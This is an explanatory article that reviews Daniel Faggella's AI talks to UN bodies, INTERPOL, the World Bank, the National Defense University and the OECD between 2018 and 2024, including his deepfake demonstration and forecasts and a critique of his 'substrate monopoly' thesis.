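# Daniel Faggella's talks on AI to the United Nations, INTERPOL, the World Bank and governments

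## Who is Daniel Faggella, and which public bodies has he addressed?

Daniel Faggella is an American entrepreneur and podcast host who founded Emerj, a firm that researches and publishes on the business uses of artificial intelligence (AI). Between July 2018 and September 2019 he spoke about AI to police officers, diplomats, health officials and military teachers at events whose hosts included United Nations bodies, INTERPOL, the World Bank and the US National Defense University. Since 2023 he has also belonged to a group of outside experts that advises the OECD on where AI may lead.

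Faggella came to AI from outside computing. According to the Lifeboat Foundation's *Daniel G. Faggella, M.A*, the fullest of his biographies, he took a degree in kinesiology and psychology at the University of Rhode Island in 2010 and a master's in positive psychology at the University of Pennsylvania in 2011. He competed in Brazilian jiu-jitsu, and one of his early businesses, Science of Skill, sold self-defence training online. In February 2017 he sold that company for more than $1 million and put the money into his AI firm, so he did not have to look for institutional investors. The firm's own biography page, Emerj's *Daniel Faggella*, gives much the same account of the money but lists the master's degree as cognitive science, completed at the end of 2012. The discrepancy is minor, but it is a reason not to rely on any one of his biographies for a date, and the same problem arises with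 the OECD.

The firm started in 2012 as TechEmergence and became Emerj in 2018. Its public output is articles and the *AI in Business Podcast*, which began in 2013 and interviews people who run AI departments at large companies and, occasionally, researchers such as Yoshua Bengio or Stuart Russell. According to the Lifeboat Foundation, the podcast has been downloaded more than six million times.

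Emerj makes its money by selling research and marketing. The OECD's profile page, *Daniel Faggella*, mentions its "AI Opportunity Landscapes", which chart where AI earns back its cost in a given industry. The Lifeboat Foundation describes a business that connects AI vendors with the people in charge of AI at Fortune 500 companies, through articles, personal introductions and "demand generation", which is marketing meant to produce sales leads. Its clients are big technology companies, consulting firms and highly valued startups. On that description, a good part of the money comes from companies with AI to sell, which bears on Emerj's claim that its founder is "an unbiased voice". The public bodies seem to have known that he spoke from industry. The OECD lists him under "Business", and by Emerj's account the UN's disarmament officials in Geneva invited him because they wanted an industry perspective.

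Faggella was chief executive of Emerj until 2025, when he became strategic adviser and founder emeritus. In April 2024 he started *The Trajectory*, a podcast and newsletter about the politics of artificial general intelligence and what might come after humanity. He made all the appearances in the table below while he was chief executive.

### The hosts and the terms

The public bodies that invited him do different kinds of work. The United Nations Interregional Crime and Justice Research Institute (UNICRI) does research and training on crime prevention and justice, and opened a Centre for AI and Robotics in The Hague in 2017. INTERPOL helps the police forces of its 194 member countries cooperate through shared databases, secure communications and training. Both descriptions come from *Artificial Intelligence and Robotics for Law Enforcement* (2019), which UNICRI and INTERPOL wrote after their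 first joint meeting on AI.

The Conference on Disarmament is the permanent forum in Geneva where states negotiate arms control, most often over nuclear and chemical weapons. The World Bank lends countries money for economic development and also runs courses for their officials, according to Emerj's account of Faggella's work there. The National Defense University in Washington prepares senior officers for higher posts. Emerj describes the typical student as a colonel or general between 35 and 55.

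Faggella belongs to the Expert Group on AI Futures at the OECD (Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development), an association of mostly wealthy democracies that compares its members' policies and drafts common standards. The OECD's AI Principles were the first that governments agreed among themselves, according to its *Expert Group on AI Futures Concept Note* (2023). The group has 54 members from at least 21 countries. Its job, according to OECD (2023), is to take stock of what AI might bring, pick the most important risks and benefits, work them into scenarios and draft recommendations for governments. For the group's second meeting, in September 2023, the secretariat had asked members to rate 131 possible risks, benefits and policy responses, first for importance and then for how much a group of like-minded governments could do about them. OECD (2024) summarises the discussion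 without naming who said what, because the group meets under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not who said it. The record therefore shows that Faggella is a member but not what he has contributed.

A few technical terms recur in his talks. *Machine vision* is software that recognises faces, objects or movements in images and video, such as a wanted person's face in security footage. A *deepfake* is AI-made video or audio in which a real person appears to say or do something they never did. Faggella prefers his own broader term, *programmatically generated content*, which covers deepfakes and any other image, sound, video or virtual world made by AI. His examples in Emerj's *Beyond Deepfakes* include faces of people who never existed, bodies that software has made to dance, 3D street scenes built from photographs, an imitation Rembrandt and music.

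*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. *Narrow AI*, by contrast, excels at specific tasks but fails at broader, human-like ones, according to UNICRI and INTERPOL's glossary.

### The appearances

The quality of the evidence varies a lot between events. The best evidence is a document in which the host names him, and there are four of these. INTERPOL (2019), in the final report on its INTERPOL World fair, lists him as one of three speakers in a session on deepfakes. UNICRI's *Expert Teleworkshop* (2020) briefly describes his talk at an online workshop on disinformation during the pandemic. The OECD lists him as a participant in the expert group's first meeting.

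UNICRI and INTERPOL thank Faggella for a technical review of their report on the July 2018 meeting in Singapore, and they list his company, Emerj, among the organisations that took part. The source for the talk itself is Emerj's *Daniel Faggella Presented at a United Nations-INTERPOL Conference on AI*.

Faggella's talk at UN Headquarters in April 2019 is only partly confirmed. UNICRI's *High-Level Event* (2019) confirms the event's date, place and subject. It names more than a dozen of the organisations that sent speakers and panellists, but the list is incomplete and includes neither Faggella nor Emerj. Emerj says his slot begins one hour and seven minutes into the UN's video recording, and it is unlikely to have made this up because anyone can check it.

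The evidence for his other appearances, including those in Geneva, at the World Bank and at the National Defense University, comes from Emerj. So does the evidence for three less familiar events. Emerj (2019) reports that he joined several roundtables on how to govern AI at the World Government Summit, a yearly conference in Dubai. Dylan Azulay, an Emerj analyst, reports in *Emerj Shares AI Best Practices at United Nations Counterterrorism Event* that Faggella spoke at a conference in Belarus hosted jointly by the Belarusian foreign ministry and the UN Office of Counter-Terrorism. Emerj's *GPAI and OECD AI Groups Merge* (2024) reports that he was in Paris for a meeting of the OECD group, held as the OECD took in the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), until then a separate international body.

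These accounts are probably right on the basics. They give exact dates and name officials who could contradict them, and their dates and places match the host's records wherever those exist. The errors are small. For example, Emerj (2019) calls INTERPOL World an annual event, but INTERPOL holds it every two years.

| Date | Host | Place | His role | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 July 2018 | INTERPOL and UNICRI | Singapore | Speaker; later a reviewer of the report | Host names him: UNICRI and INTERPOL, as reviewer. For the talk, Emerj alone |
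| 16 August 2018 | Conference on Disarmament | Geneva | Panellist | Emerj alone |
| 10 and 24 September, 1 October 2018 | World Bank | Romania, Thailand, South Africa | Paid researcher and presenter | Emerj alone |
| 24 October 2018 | National Defense University | Washington, DC | Guest speaker | Emerj alone |
| 10–12 February 2019 | United Arab Emirates (World Government Summit) | Dubai | Roundtable participant | Emerj alone |
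| 2 April 2019 | UNICRI, INTERPOL and the UN missions of Georgia, the Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates | UN Headquarters, New York | Speaker | Host confirms only the event: UNICRI. Emerj cites the UN recording |
| 2–4 July 2019 | INTERPOL (INTERPOL World) | Singapore | Speaker | Host names him: INTERPOL |
| 3–4 September 2019 | Belarusian foreign ministry and UN Office of Counter-Terrorism | Belarus | Speaker | Emerj alone: Azulay |
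| 22 May 2020 | UNICRI | Online, from Turin | Speaker | Host names him: UNICRI |
| 13 July 2023 | OECD | No venue given | Group member | Host names him: OECD |
| 12–13 November 2024 | OECD and GPAI | Paris | Group member | Emerj alone for his attendance; OECD confirms membership |

Eight of the eleven entries fall within fourteen months, and the first four fall within fifteen weeks. After September 2019 there is one online workshop, then a three-year gap before the OECD group. The last entry is from November 2024.

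The talks must have clustered partly because one invitation led to another. UNICRI or INTERPOL was involved in four of the events, and Emerj reports that the head of INTERPOL's Innovation Centre invited Faggella to the 2019 fair after seeing him in New York. Timing probably mattered too. In 2018 these institutions were only starting on AI. The Singapore meeting was INTERPOL's first on the subject, and Emerj says the panellists in Geneva had to explain fairly basic concepts to the delegates. This made the institutions a good market for Faggella, whose business is explaining AI to non-engineers. By February 2019 Emerj was already finding policy people better informed than a year or two earlier, and a year later the pandemic shut down the conference circuit. It is unclear whether better-informed audiences or the pandemic did more to end the run of talks.

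Sources disagree about when he started at the OECD. Emerj says he joined the OECD's AI expert group in 2018. The Lifeboat Foundation says he has been a member of the AI Futures group "since 2019", but the OECD first convened that group in 2023. Both dates most likely refer to ONE AI, the OECD's wider network of AI experts. The OECD also lists him as a member of that network, and the Lifeboat Foundation says he joined it around the time it was founded.

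Short biographies reduce all this to a few names. Emerj's version lists "presentations for the World Bank, the United Nations, INTERPOL", and the OECD profile names the same three in a similar sentence. The list isn't false, but the names cover very different things.

Faggella's World Bank talks came from a paid commission, for which Emerj interviewed about 20 specialists and he presented the results to health and technology officials at three regional workshops. His INTERPOL appearances were at a meeting of 47 people in 2018 and, a year later, at one of 32 working sessions at a fair with more than 6,000 visitors. "The United Nations" is the broadest of the three labels, covering a panel in front of disarmament delegates, an online workshop with just over 40 participants, a conference in Belarus and an event in New York. About 150 people attended the New York event, and his slot lasted seven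 minutes at most, judging by the timings Emerj gives for the recording. It was held in the General Assembly's building but was not a session of the Assembly.

The short form also does not distinguish between speaking to an institution and working for one. Only the World Bank commission, the review of the UNICRI–INTERPOL report and the OECD group clearly involved a public body asking Faggella to do more than give a talk or join a discussion.

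## What did he tell police and security officials?

Faggella's three main security talks build on one another. In Singapore in July 2018, he described what software could recognise in video and what it could fake, and nine months later in New York he showed a fake. In Singapore in July 2019, he argued that governments and technology companies would fight over the virtual worlds that such software makes possible.

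### Singapore, July 2018

A year after the first meeting, Emerj credited Anita Hazenberg, director of INTERPOL's Innovation Centre, with inviting Faggella. Its original account did not say who invited him. Hazenberg ran the meeting with Irakli Beridze, head of UNICRI's AI centre, and they wanted companies to take part. Of the 47 participants, 25 came from law enforcement and 14 from companies. The police varied widely in how much they knew about AI.

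Faggella's slides cover detection tools and creation tools. The detection tools pick out faces, behaviour and posture in footage. He thought police could borrow from the machine vision already used in shops and factories, for instance to spot anomalies on security cameras. The creation tools fake a person's movement, face and voice. According to Emerj, he warned that criminals could use them to make videos of events that never happened, and that police could use them to falsify evidence.

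One of Faggella's slides reads "privacy is dying". In their report on the meeting, his hosts, UNICRI and INTERPOL, instead treat privacy as a human right under the Universal Declaration. They urge police to settle the ethics of these tools before using them widely, or risk losing the public's confidence. Faggella's forecast doesn't contradict their rule, but an officer who believed the forecast might see less point in following the rule.

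Faggella was more cautious about prediction than much of his audience. He expected systems to flag suspicious behaviour for a human analyst to check, rather than to predict crimes. The police forces in the room named "prediction and analysis" more often than any other use of AI. One force had already approved a system that forecasts where and when crime is likely, and participants also suggested software to predict who might become radicalised. The market seems to have developed as Faggella expected, at least for a while. At INTERPOL World the following summer, Emerj found that sellers of biometrics and computer vision greatly outnumbered sellers of predictive policing, though this was one visitor's impression of a trade fair.

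His boldest claim was that within two to four years any high-school student would be able to fake a person's video and voice. The last part of this section covers whether that forecast was right.

The closing slide offered Emerj's services, so the talk was partly a sales pitch, but it was not the only one at the meeting. UNICRI's *Tackling future policing challenges with AI and robotics* (2018) describes several firms demonstrating facial recognition and incident prediction to the police there.

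### His part in the UNICRI–INTERPOL report

The report on the meeting came out in March 2019. In it, UNICRI and INTERPOL thank Faggella, Thomas Campbell of FutureGrasp and James Butcher of Kairos for their "technical review of and contribution to this report". "Contribution" suggests they did more than check a draft, but it is unclear from the acknowledgement who contributed what.

Annex II refers readers to an agenda in Annex III, but Annex III is a list of participating organisations. The report contains no agenda, so it does not show who gave which talk.

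Some passages do look familiar. A list of possible machine vision applications closely matches slides 5 to 9 of his deck. It includes:

- software that notices shoplifting or loitering
- face recognition that works despite hats, sunglasses or beards
- monitoring of sound, movement and occupancy in a room
- reading a suspect's emotions
- detecting when someone has deliberately altered their appearance

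UNICRI and INTERPOL describe these as ideas that participants presented and discussed, so his talk is a plausible source for some of them, as are the other speakers and the two other reviewers.

The chapter on how machine learning works is a weaker match. It describes a police project in four steps, and one of its three examples is shoplifting. First, police and data scientists work out whether the decision they want to automate can be turned into data. People then label footage as theft or ordinary shopping. The trained system alerts security staff to possible thefts, and when thieves change their methods, people label new footage and retrain it. Faggella had told the meeting that retail tools could carry over to policing, which hints at a link to the chapter but isn't enough to credit him with it.

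The warning about fake video has a clearer origin. UNICRI and INTERPOL take it from *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), by Miles Brundage and 25 co-authors. The paper lists face-swapping among the political uses of AI and warns of the risk to evidence in court. Faggella's warning in Singapore was therefore already a known one. It was still mostly about the future, because police had seen little criminal use of AI by then.

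### New York, April 2019

UNICRI and INTERPOL presented the report at their next joint event, a three-hour session at UN Headquarters on 2 April 2019. This time Beridze invited Faggella, and Emerj says Beridze wanted him to show the delegates what AI could already fake.

The organisers also wanted companies there for a more general reason. Vladimir Voronkov, head of the UN Office of Counter-Terrorism, told the meeting that the private sector often owned both the knowledge and the infrastructure behind new technology (*Statement by Mr. Vladimir Voronkov*, 2019). John Miller, the New York Police Department's deputy commissioner for intelligence and counterterrorism, was blunter when Faggella questioned him during a panel. He expected vendors to invent the products and said police departments would need enough skilled people to vet and buy them.

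For the demonstration, Emerj made a deepfake of Bettina Tucci Bartsiotas, UNICRI's acting director. The team had one minute of video of her talking about deepfakes. They replaced some of her words with "pineapple pizza", put a model of her face on another person's head, had that person speak, and edited her voice to fit. They used open-source software and had very little money and a tight deadline. A second video explained what the technology could mean for law enforcement.

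Emerj, which is also the source for the description of the video, reports that the deepfake "kicked off the event" after some formal statements and got some good laughs. UNICRI's advance notice of the event, *Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* (2019), confirms that UN Web TV was to stream the session live but does not list Emerj among the panellists.

The clip was a good demonstration because diplomats who had never thought about synthetic video could watch a familiar official say something absurd, and most public figures have more than one minute of footage online. It was weaker as evidence of danger because the audience knew it was fake, so it didn't have to fool anyone. It also took a professional team to make, and Faggella wrote afterwards that the work "isn't easy with these limitations".

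In *Beyond Deepfakes*, an essay he wrote later that year, Faggella says that the presentation had to be short and that some of his remarks, about government control of the virtual world and AI newscasters used for propaganda in China, "were asked to be removed". He doesn't say who asked or why. Emerj's page about the event doesn't mention this, so the claim rests on one sentence of Faggella's own.

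It is still believable. His slot was seven minutes at most, which might explain a cut by itself. A UN body hosting delegates would also have an obvious reason to avoid accusing a member state of propaganda, and Voronkov, speaking at the same event, criticised terrorist groups by name but no government. Calling the cut censorship would go too far, particularly as Faggella was free to publish the points and did.

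The essay gives a fair idea of what the delegates missed. Faggella imagines AI newscasters that tell each county, or each individual viewer, whatever suits the ruling party. He argues that democracies are more exposed than one-party states, because a state that filters its own internet can send fakes abroad while keeping foreign fakes out. Rival factions inside a democracy can also use the same tools on each other. His third fear is that open countries, once they stop trusting any outside information, will close themselves off too. This is the best argument in the essay because it assumes only that people react to unreliable information by trusting fewer sources, and doesn't depend on a forecast about virtual worlds.

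### INTERPOL World, July 2019

Hazenberg invited Faggella to speak at INTERPOL World, where the subject cut from his UN remarks became his main theme. Faggella's talk was titled "AI, Programmatically Generated Content, and Power". According to Emerj, he described competition between countries and big technology companies, and how governments might try to own what people experience online to protect their power and improve security.

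INTERPOL's summary describes a more practical discussion. Faggella shared the session with Patrick Voss-De Haan, head of cybercrime research at Germany's federal criminal police, and Toufi Saliba, chief executive of the technology company Toda Network. According to the summary, the speakers worried that fakes would spread quickly on social media and fool security systems that check faces and fingerprints. They recommended informing the public, writing guidelines for recognising deepfakes, and tagging fakes as they appear. The summary doesn't mention states competing with companies. It covers three speakers in two paragraphs, so Faggella may still have made that argument, but the omission suggests that the police found other points more useful.

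He makes the full argument in Emerj's *Substrate Monopoly*. The thesis dates from 2019 or earlier, since he quotes it in *Beyond Deepfakes*, but the current text is from about mid-2023. By "substrate" he means the computers that host people's digital lives and run AI. His reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. People will spend more and more of their lives in digital environments, and will come to prefer them to the physical world.
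2. AI will generate those environments and tailor them to each person.
3. All of this has to run on physical machines.
4. Whoever controls the machines therefore controls what people experience, and "effectively controls human destiny".
5. So for the rest of the century, all competition between the most powerful countries and organisations will be about gaining that control.

Step 3 is plainly true, but step 1 is half true. Work, friendship and entertainment have moved online, as he expected, but the immersive worlds he had in mind have been slow to arrive. Facebook renamed itself Meta in October 2021 to build one, and *Masters of the Metaverse* still describes the project as an "elusive pursuit". His main evidence comes from Japan, where he links young recluses, video games and suicide. He writes in *Beyond Deepfakes* that suicide rates rose over the previous two decades as reclusiveness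 spread, but Japan's yearly suicides fell by about 40 per cent between 2003 and 2019.

The fourth step is the one that fails, and Faggella supplies most of the evidence against it himself. He considers five contenders: hardware companies, developers of AI models, companies such as Apple and Google that own the relationship with users, governments, and international organisations. If controlling the machines meant controlling everything, the hardware companies should win, but he finds it hard to imagine them getting much further than they have. He thinks model developers are in trouble too, because open-source rivals are catching up cheaply, and he quotes a leaked Google memo to that effect. He favours the companies that own the user relationship.

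That may well be right, but it is a different theory. In his own account, power is spread over several interdependent layers. Apple can put pressure on Meta through its privacy settings, a model developer needs somebody else's users, and a government can threaten to ban TikTok. He is describing a standoff, and he gives no convincing reason why it should end in a monopoly.

Faggella could reply that one player might capture several layers at once. A government, for example, might make an AI company an offer it "could not refuse", as he puts it. This is the best defence of the thesis, and nobody can rule it out, but step 5 would still fail because powerful states have plenty to fight over besides AI. Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 for territory, and Faggella mentions that war only as a testing ground for military AI.

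The smaller claim that survives is that companies that decide what users see, without explaining how, influence how those users perceive the world, as Schneier on Security's *The Hacking of Culture and the Creation of Socio-Technical Debt* (2024) argues. Governments have good reason to care who those companies are. But this influence doesn't necessarily amount to control. The New Atlantis' *The New Control Society* describes a familiar view in which platforms instead break the old power of state and media and leave a society that agrees on nothing. If that is even partly right, a company could decide what users see and still be unable to steer them.

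Faggella gives international organisations, which hosted most of his talks, a modest role. He writes that "no one imagines" they will win the contest, but he wants them to have a bigger say as referees. His model is the OECD's global minimum tax, which 138 countries had endorsed.

### Did the deepfake forecast come true?

Two to four years from July 2018 is between mid-2020 and mid-2022. Whether Faggella was right depends on how good the pupil's fake has to be.

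If a crude fake counts, he was right, and face-swapping arrived a little sooner than he predicted. By September 2019, the Chinese phone app Zao could put users' faces into film clips using a single photograph. Convincing fakes took longer. In March 2022, a video circulated in which Ukraine's president appeared to tell his soldiers to surrender. Even this piece of wartime propaganda was so stiff that viewers spotted it at once. Good voice cloning reached ordinary users in early 2023, when the company ElevenLabs opened its tool to the public. A pupil who wanted a believable face and voice in the same clip probably had to wait until 2023 or later. He was right about the direction and perhaps a year or two early on quality, which is respectable for a forecast made in 2018.

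His other short-term forecasts had mixed results. In *Beyond Deepfakes* he predicted that within two years software would make videos of people dancing that were almost impossible to tell from real ones, but in 2021 the difference was still easy to see. He also predicted that computer-made landscapes would pass for photographs within two or three years, and the image generators of 2022 came close.

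In July 2025 the International Telecommunication Union, the UN's technology agency, urged companies to use advanced tools to detect and remove deepfakes because it was worried about election interference and financial fraud, according to Allwork.Space's *UN Report Urges Global Approach To Detect AI-Driven Deepfakes* (2025). Faggella had seen the political danger clearly but had much less to say about fraud. All three of the near-term threats in his 2019 essay are political. The INTERPOL session came closer to addressing fraud, with its warning about people impersonating others.

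The demonstrations at UN Headquarters have also changed. In 2019 delegates needed convincing that deepfakes were possible. In December 2025 the Austrian Institute of Technology (AIT) gave a demonstration at a counter-terrorism event there, and AIT's *Capabilities Demo* (2025) lists the subject as detecting deepfakes.

UNICRI has meanwhile found uses for the technology. In the institute's magazine, *Generative artificial intelligence for human rights* (Yavuz and Vermeulen, 2026) cites the Pakistani politician Imran Khan, who campaigned from prison with deepfaked speeches. In July 2024 UNICRI published a video of Beridze, the official who had commissioned the pineapple pizza clip, introducing his centre in all six official UN languages. He doesn't speak all six, so UNICRI used AI to generate the speech (UNICRI, *AI-Irakli Beridze Introducing the Centre in All Six UN Languages*, 2024).

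## What did he tell diplomats, health officials and military teachers?

Faggella's talks to police and security officials were mostly about what AI would soon make possible. Between August and October 2018, in Geneva, at the World Bank workshops and at the National Defense University, he talked more about what AI could already do and what institutions need before they can use it.

### Geneva, August 2018

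The Geneva invitation came through Wendell Wallach, whom Digital Watch's *Transformations on the Horizon* describes as an ethicist and Yale scholar. He put Faggella in touch with Anja Kaspersen of the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, who wanted someone from industry who could explain to diplomats what AI startups were building. A United Nations report on arms talks that April lists her as director of the office's Geneva branch, though Emerj's wording could suggest that she ran the whole office.

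According to Emerj, the other panellists included technologists from the Red Cross, senior UN staff, specialists in autonomous weapons and leaders of disarmament non-profits. Delegates from countries including the United States, Russia, India and Pakistan listened through interpreters. They asked Faggella what AI could do now and why it is so hard to keep people who can build it. They also asked about disarmament and military uses such as machine vision. Emerj doesn't report his answers.

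The question about machine vision was a good one for that audience. Software that finds a shoplifter in security footage works much like software that finds a vehicle in drone footage, and an inspector can't count software as he would count missiles. The Conference came back to the problem the following June, when Kerstin Vignard of the UN's disarmament research institute suggested that military AI outside weapons, such as image recognition and decision support, might create the kinds of instability that arms control usually deals with, according to UN Geneva (2019).

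Emerj says that Faggella was a panellist "at the Conference on Disarmament" on 16 August. The Conference was in session then, since the last part of its year ran from 30 July to 14 September, according to UN Geneva's *Conference on Disarmament Closes Its 2018 Session* (2018). But he probably didn't speak at a formal meeting, because the Conference closed a public plenary on 14 August without setting a date for the next one, according to UN Geneva's *Conference on Disarmament Hears Statements on the United Nations Secretary-General’s Disarmament Agenda* (2018).

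A better match is an informal event on 17 August. Michael Møller, the Conference's secretary-general, announced ten days beforehand that he would host a dialogue between delegates and civil society on scientific advances, new technology and disarmament (Møller, 2018, *Plenière de la Conférence du Désarmement*), and confirmed in October that it had taken place (Møller, 2018, *Bi-Annual Civil Society Briefing*). The subject fits, and so does a panel that included non-profits. The date is one day out, but Emerj's page mentions Faggella's session at the National Defense University, so he wrote or revised the page at least two months after the panel and could easily have got the date wrong by a day.

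Faggella may instead have spoken to the fifth of the subsidiary bodies that the Conference set up in February 2018 to discuss its agenda items in more technical depth. This body heard outside experts on new technology, and its coordinator, the Belarusian ambassador Yury Ambrazevich, later said that the expert sessions had covered the weaponisation of AI. One of those experts was the arms control researcher Pavel Podvig, whose talk on 23 August is preserved in *New technologies and weapons of mass destruction* (Podvig, 2018). If Faggella spoke to this body, he took part in the Conference's own work. None of these UN records lists the speakers for 16 or 17 August, so it is unclear which event he addressed, though the civil society dialogue is more likely.

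### The World Bank workshops

The World Bank commissioned Emerj to research what AI might mean for low- and middle-income countries. The Bank's lead for "decision and delivery science" had subscribed to Emerj's mailing list for two years, and she went straight to the firm when she needed a company to do the research. Emerj interviewed people with doctorates in AI and a background in healthcare. It asked them which technologies those countries could soon get, and in particular which tools cost so little to integrate that a health system could start using them at once.

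Faggella adjusted the findings slightly for each of the three regions. He also told officials which technologies they did not yet have the data or staff to use. In smaller groups, he helped delegates work through possible projects by asking what the AI would do, what data it would need and what result it should aim for.

Faggella writes that many medical stations in countries like Kenya and Zimbabwe tracked everything on paper and had no real data infrastructure. He thought it made no sense to offer them experimental AI.

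To see why, suppose a network of clinics wants software that predicts which HIV patients will stop taking their medicine. Treatment adherence was a priority he had noticed in South Africa. The software has to learn from records of when thousands of past patients visited, what they collected and whether they dropped out. If those records are on paper, they are spread across hundreds of ledgers, and the same woman may appear under two spellings at two clinics. Staff could type them all up once, but the software would also need data from each new visit, or its predictions would soon become outdated. Without a record of who dropped out, nobody could tell whether the predictions were accurate.

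So the network should start with a shared digital register and one ID number per patient. That alone lets a nurse pull up a list of everyone who missed a collection, without AI. Prediction comes later, if the list isn't enough.

His interviewees added two conditions. A country should write rules that keep health data private but still let researchers use it, and it should avoid closed systems that can't work with open-source tools. Both are sensible, but the second is easy to neglect when a vendor offers a complete package.

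He had much less to offer on how to build the data systems themselves. He came away thinking that no country had mastered the problem and no expert had a step-by-step plan. That is probably too gloomy, because Estonia had run a national system of electronic health records since 2008, though a working record system is easier to build than one ready for AI. He expected rich countries such as Switzerland and Singapore to work out the fundamentals. In the meantime, the experts suggested finding modern tools by going to events and meeting people from profitable health systems that already used AI. That advice would be of little use to an official whose ministry can't afford computers for its clinics.

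The Bank already knew about the data problem. *Cognitive analytics*, a June 2018 slide deck by three of its staff, Gorgens, Kak and Wilson, lists missing electronic records and unresolved privacy concerns among the obstacles to AI in health. They warn that big data is "no magic bullet" if the records are out of date. Their main example follows the order Faggella recommended. India's child nutrition programme already had a large digital system for tracking its village centres, but managers had to interpret the dashboards themselves. Gorgens, Kak and Wilson suggest that the next step was to add software that flags unusual centres and picks out those that need help.

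Faggella therefore contributed outside confirmation more than new discoveries, in language a minister could follow. That can still be worth paying for, and he says clients commonly hire Emerj to translate the state of the art for non-technical leaders.

The World Bank's *Artificial intelligence, big data* confirms the workshops but names neither Faggella nor Emerj. It describes a five-day course in Bangkok for officials and academics from 15 countries, and similar courses in Bucharest and Pretoria. The course began with the "landscape" for AI in health and nutrition. Faggella uses the same word for his own presentation, so he presumably gave that part. Much of the rest was practice with tools such as Optima HIV, which calculates how to divide an HIV budget between programmes to prevent the most infections or deaths. The Thai team planned to use what it had learned to help cut new infections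 from 6,500 a year to under 1,000 by 2030.

The practical core of the course was thus fairly conventional analysis, which put Faggella's advice closer to the position of the Institute for Transformative Technologies than to the Bank's publicity. The institute (2019) compared four ways to speed up development: direct measures such as irrigation, conventional analytics, long-term data infrastructure and new-generation AI. It judged AI the least likely to make a difference by the UN's 2030 deadline. The Bank's own article is much more positive about AI, describing its use to map poverty from space and as a virtual mentor in classrooms.

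### How the advice compares with the World Development Report 2026

Eight years later, the World Bank made AI the subject of its flagship study, *World Development Report 2026*, which sets out three stages called adopt, adapt and advance. A country adopts existing tools, adapts them to its own languages and conditions, and only then, if ever, advances to building leading models of its own. The Bank says the last stage isn't realistic for most developing countries in the near future.

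Much of this agrees with what Faggella told officials in 2018. Both he and the Bank start with cheap tools that already work and treat data and skilled people as things a country must build up over years. He also warned about closed systems, and the Bank similarly wants national systems to work with several suppliers so that no country is locked into one.

Faggella and the World Bank differ over what a place with poor infrastructure can do in the meantime. In Faggella's example, a clinic that kept paper records had to wait. The Bank now recommends "small AI", low-cost tools that work through text messages, voice calls and basic phones, even where electricity and internet access are limited. A nurse who keeps her records in a ledger could still call a service and describe a patient's symptoms.

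Most of this difference comes from the technology. In 2018, a health system that wanted AI usually had to train it for one task on suitable examples, often its own. A language model is already trained on an enormous amount of text, so the clinic can ask it a question without supplying a database. Faggella didn't anticipate this in his account of the workshops, but hardly anyone in government or development was planning for it at the time.

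His advice still holds for the HIV example. A language model can tell a nurse how to encourage a patient to keep taking medicine, but it can't tell her which of her 3,000 patients missed last month's collection unless somebody has recorded it. AI weather forecasts, the Bank's favourite success, need no records from the farmer because satellites and weather stations elsewhere supply the data. So Faggella's rule is right for tasks that depend on the institution's own records.

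The Bank also puts more weight than Faggella did on adapting tools to local conditions. It says this brings the biggest benefits, because a tool trained in rich countries may give advice that doesn't suit local norms. Faggella noticed that needs varied from country to country, but he drew a lesson about which projects to choose and said little about changing the tools.

AI also has not spread in quite the order he might have expected. He looked to rich countries to solve the data problem first, which suggests that AI would reach other countries slowly. But according to the World Bank, middle-income countries made up half of ChatGPT's global traffic within six months of its launch, whereas electricity took about 40 years to reach lower-income countries. Using a chatbot is much easier than rebuilding a hospital's records, though, and the Bank expects productivity to rise slowly wherever power,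 schooling and local data are lacking.

### The National Defense University, October 2018

Contacts at the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that helps the armed forces buy commercial technology, introduced Faggella to a professor at the National Defense University who wanted to work AI into the curriculum. (The unit is separate from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, though Emerj calls it "essentially an arm" of DARPA.) On 24 October he met with a group that consisted mostly of the university's teachers and included an Air Force general.

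He made a few points and left out anything technical. He wanted to give officers enough understanding to deal with defence contractors and recognise which problems suit AI. The group asked about hiring, the stages of AI adoption and why large institutions find it so hard. An Army participant asked about uses of AI for tanks and Humvees.

Emerj mentions a framework for judging problems but doesn't describe it. The questions he had used in the World Bank groups a few weeks earlier suggest how it might work. An officer might want AI to predict which Humvees will break down. The data would be maintenance logs and sensor readings, and the goal would be fewer breakdowns on operations. If half the units keep poor logs, the project has the same data problem as the clinic with paper records. An officer who knows this can ask a contractor where the system's training data came from and whether anyone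 has tested it on the Army's own vehicles.

The university had its own AI expertise. Two months earlier, one of its staff, Lydia Kostopoulos, had sat on a UN expert panel about military uses of AI, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2018 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2018). Faggella could add experience of how companies buy AI and where their projects go wrong.

The discussion also covered how the United States compared with China, Israel and the EU in AI capabilities and talent. Faggella says he is most passionate about this part of the subject, and he regretted having too little time to discuss China. Otherwise, he found that senior officers wanted to know the same things as business executives: what is possible, what is working and where they could apply it.

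### Were policymakers behind business leaders?

After Geneva, Faggella concluded that policymakers were "much further behind" executives in industries such as banking and pharmaceuticals. The panellists had to explain basic concepts, and he sensed curiosity and scepticism but none of the "ravenous optimism" he remembered from business a few years before. He attributes this to competition, since banks can see rivals making money from machine learning but diplomats have no rivals whose results would pressure them to act.

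The explanation is good and fits what he found in Washington. Armed forces do have rivals, and the officers there asked about AI much as executives do. Some wider evidence also supports it. The World Bank's article on the workshops says that the public sector makes the least use of AI and big data, but it gives no figures, and using AI is different from understanding it.

His comparison was also unfair to the diplomats. He compared arms control delegates, whose work seldom involved AI, with the executives he knew best, who ran AI departments or followed a publication about AI. Randomly chosen bank managers might have needed the same introduction. It would be fairer to compare government technology chiefs with their counterparts in companies. He met some suitable officials at the World Bank workshops but doesn't report how much they knew.

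He also thought that discussion of AI was new in government, "at least at the UN". He was wrong about one important subject, autonomous weapons. States had been discussing them informally in Geneva since 2014 and held their first formal expert meeting in November 2017, according to United Nations (2018). At the Conference's plenary on 14 August, days before his panel, Venezuela called for a ban on such weapons and Germany listed new technologies among the most important challenges facing the Conference.

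A delegate may have a firm position on whether a machine should decide to kill and still not know how software learns to recognise a tank. Kaspersen's invitation suggests that she saw such a gap, and she was far better placed than Faggella to judge, since she worked with the delegates and had addressed the autonomous weapons talks herself that April. His claim is believable as a description of the technical knowledge of the people in that room, but a few rooms in one autumn are too little evidence to generalise much further.

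## Has he advised these bodies on artificial general intelligence?

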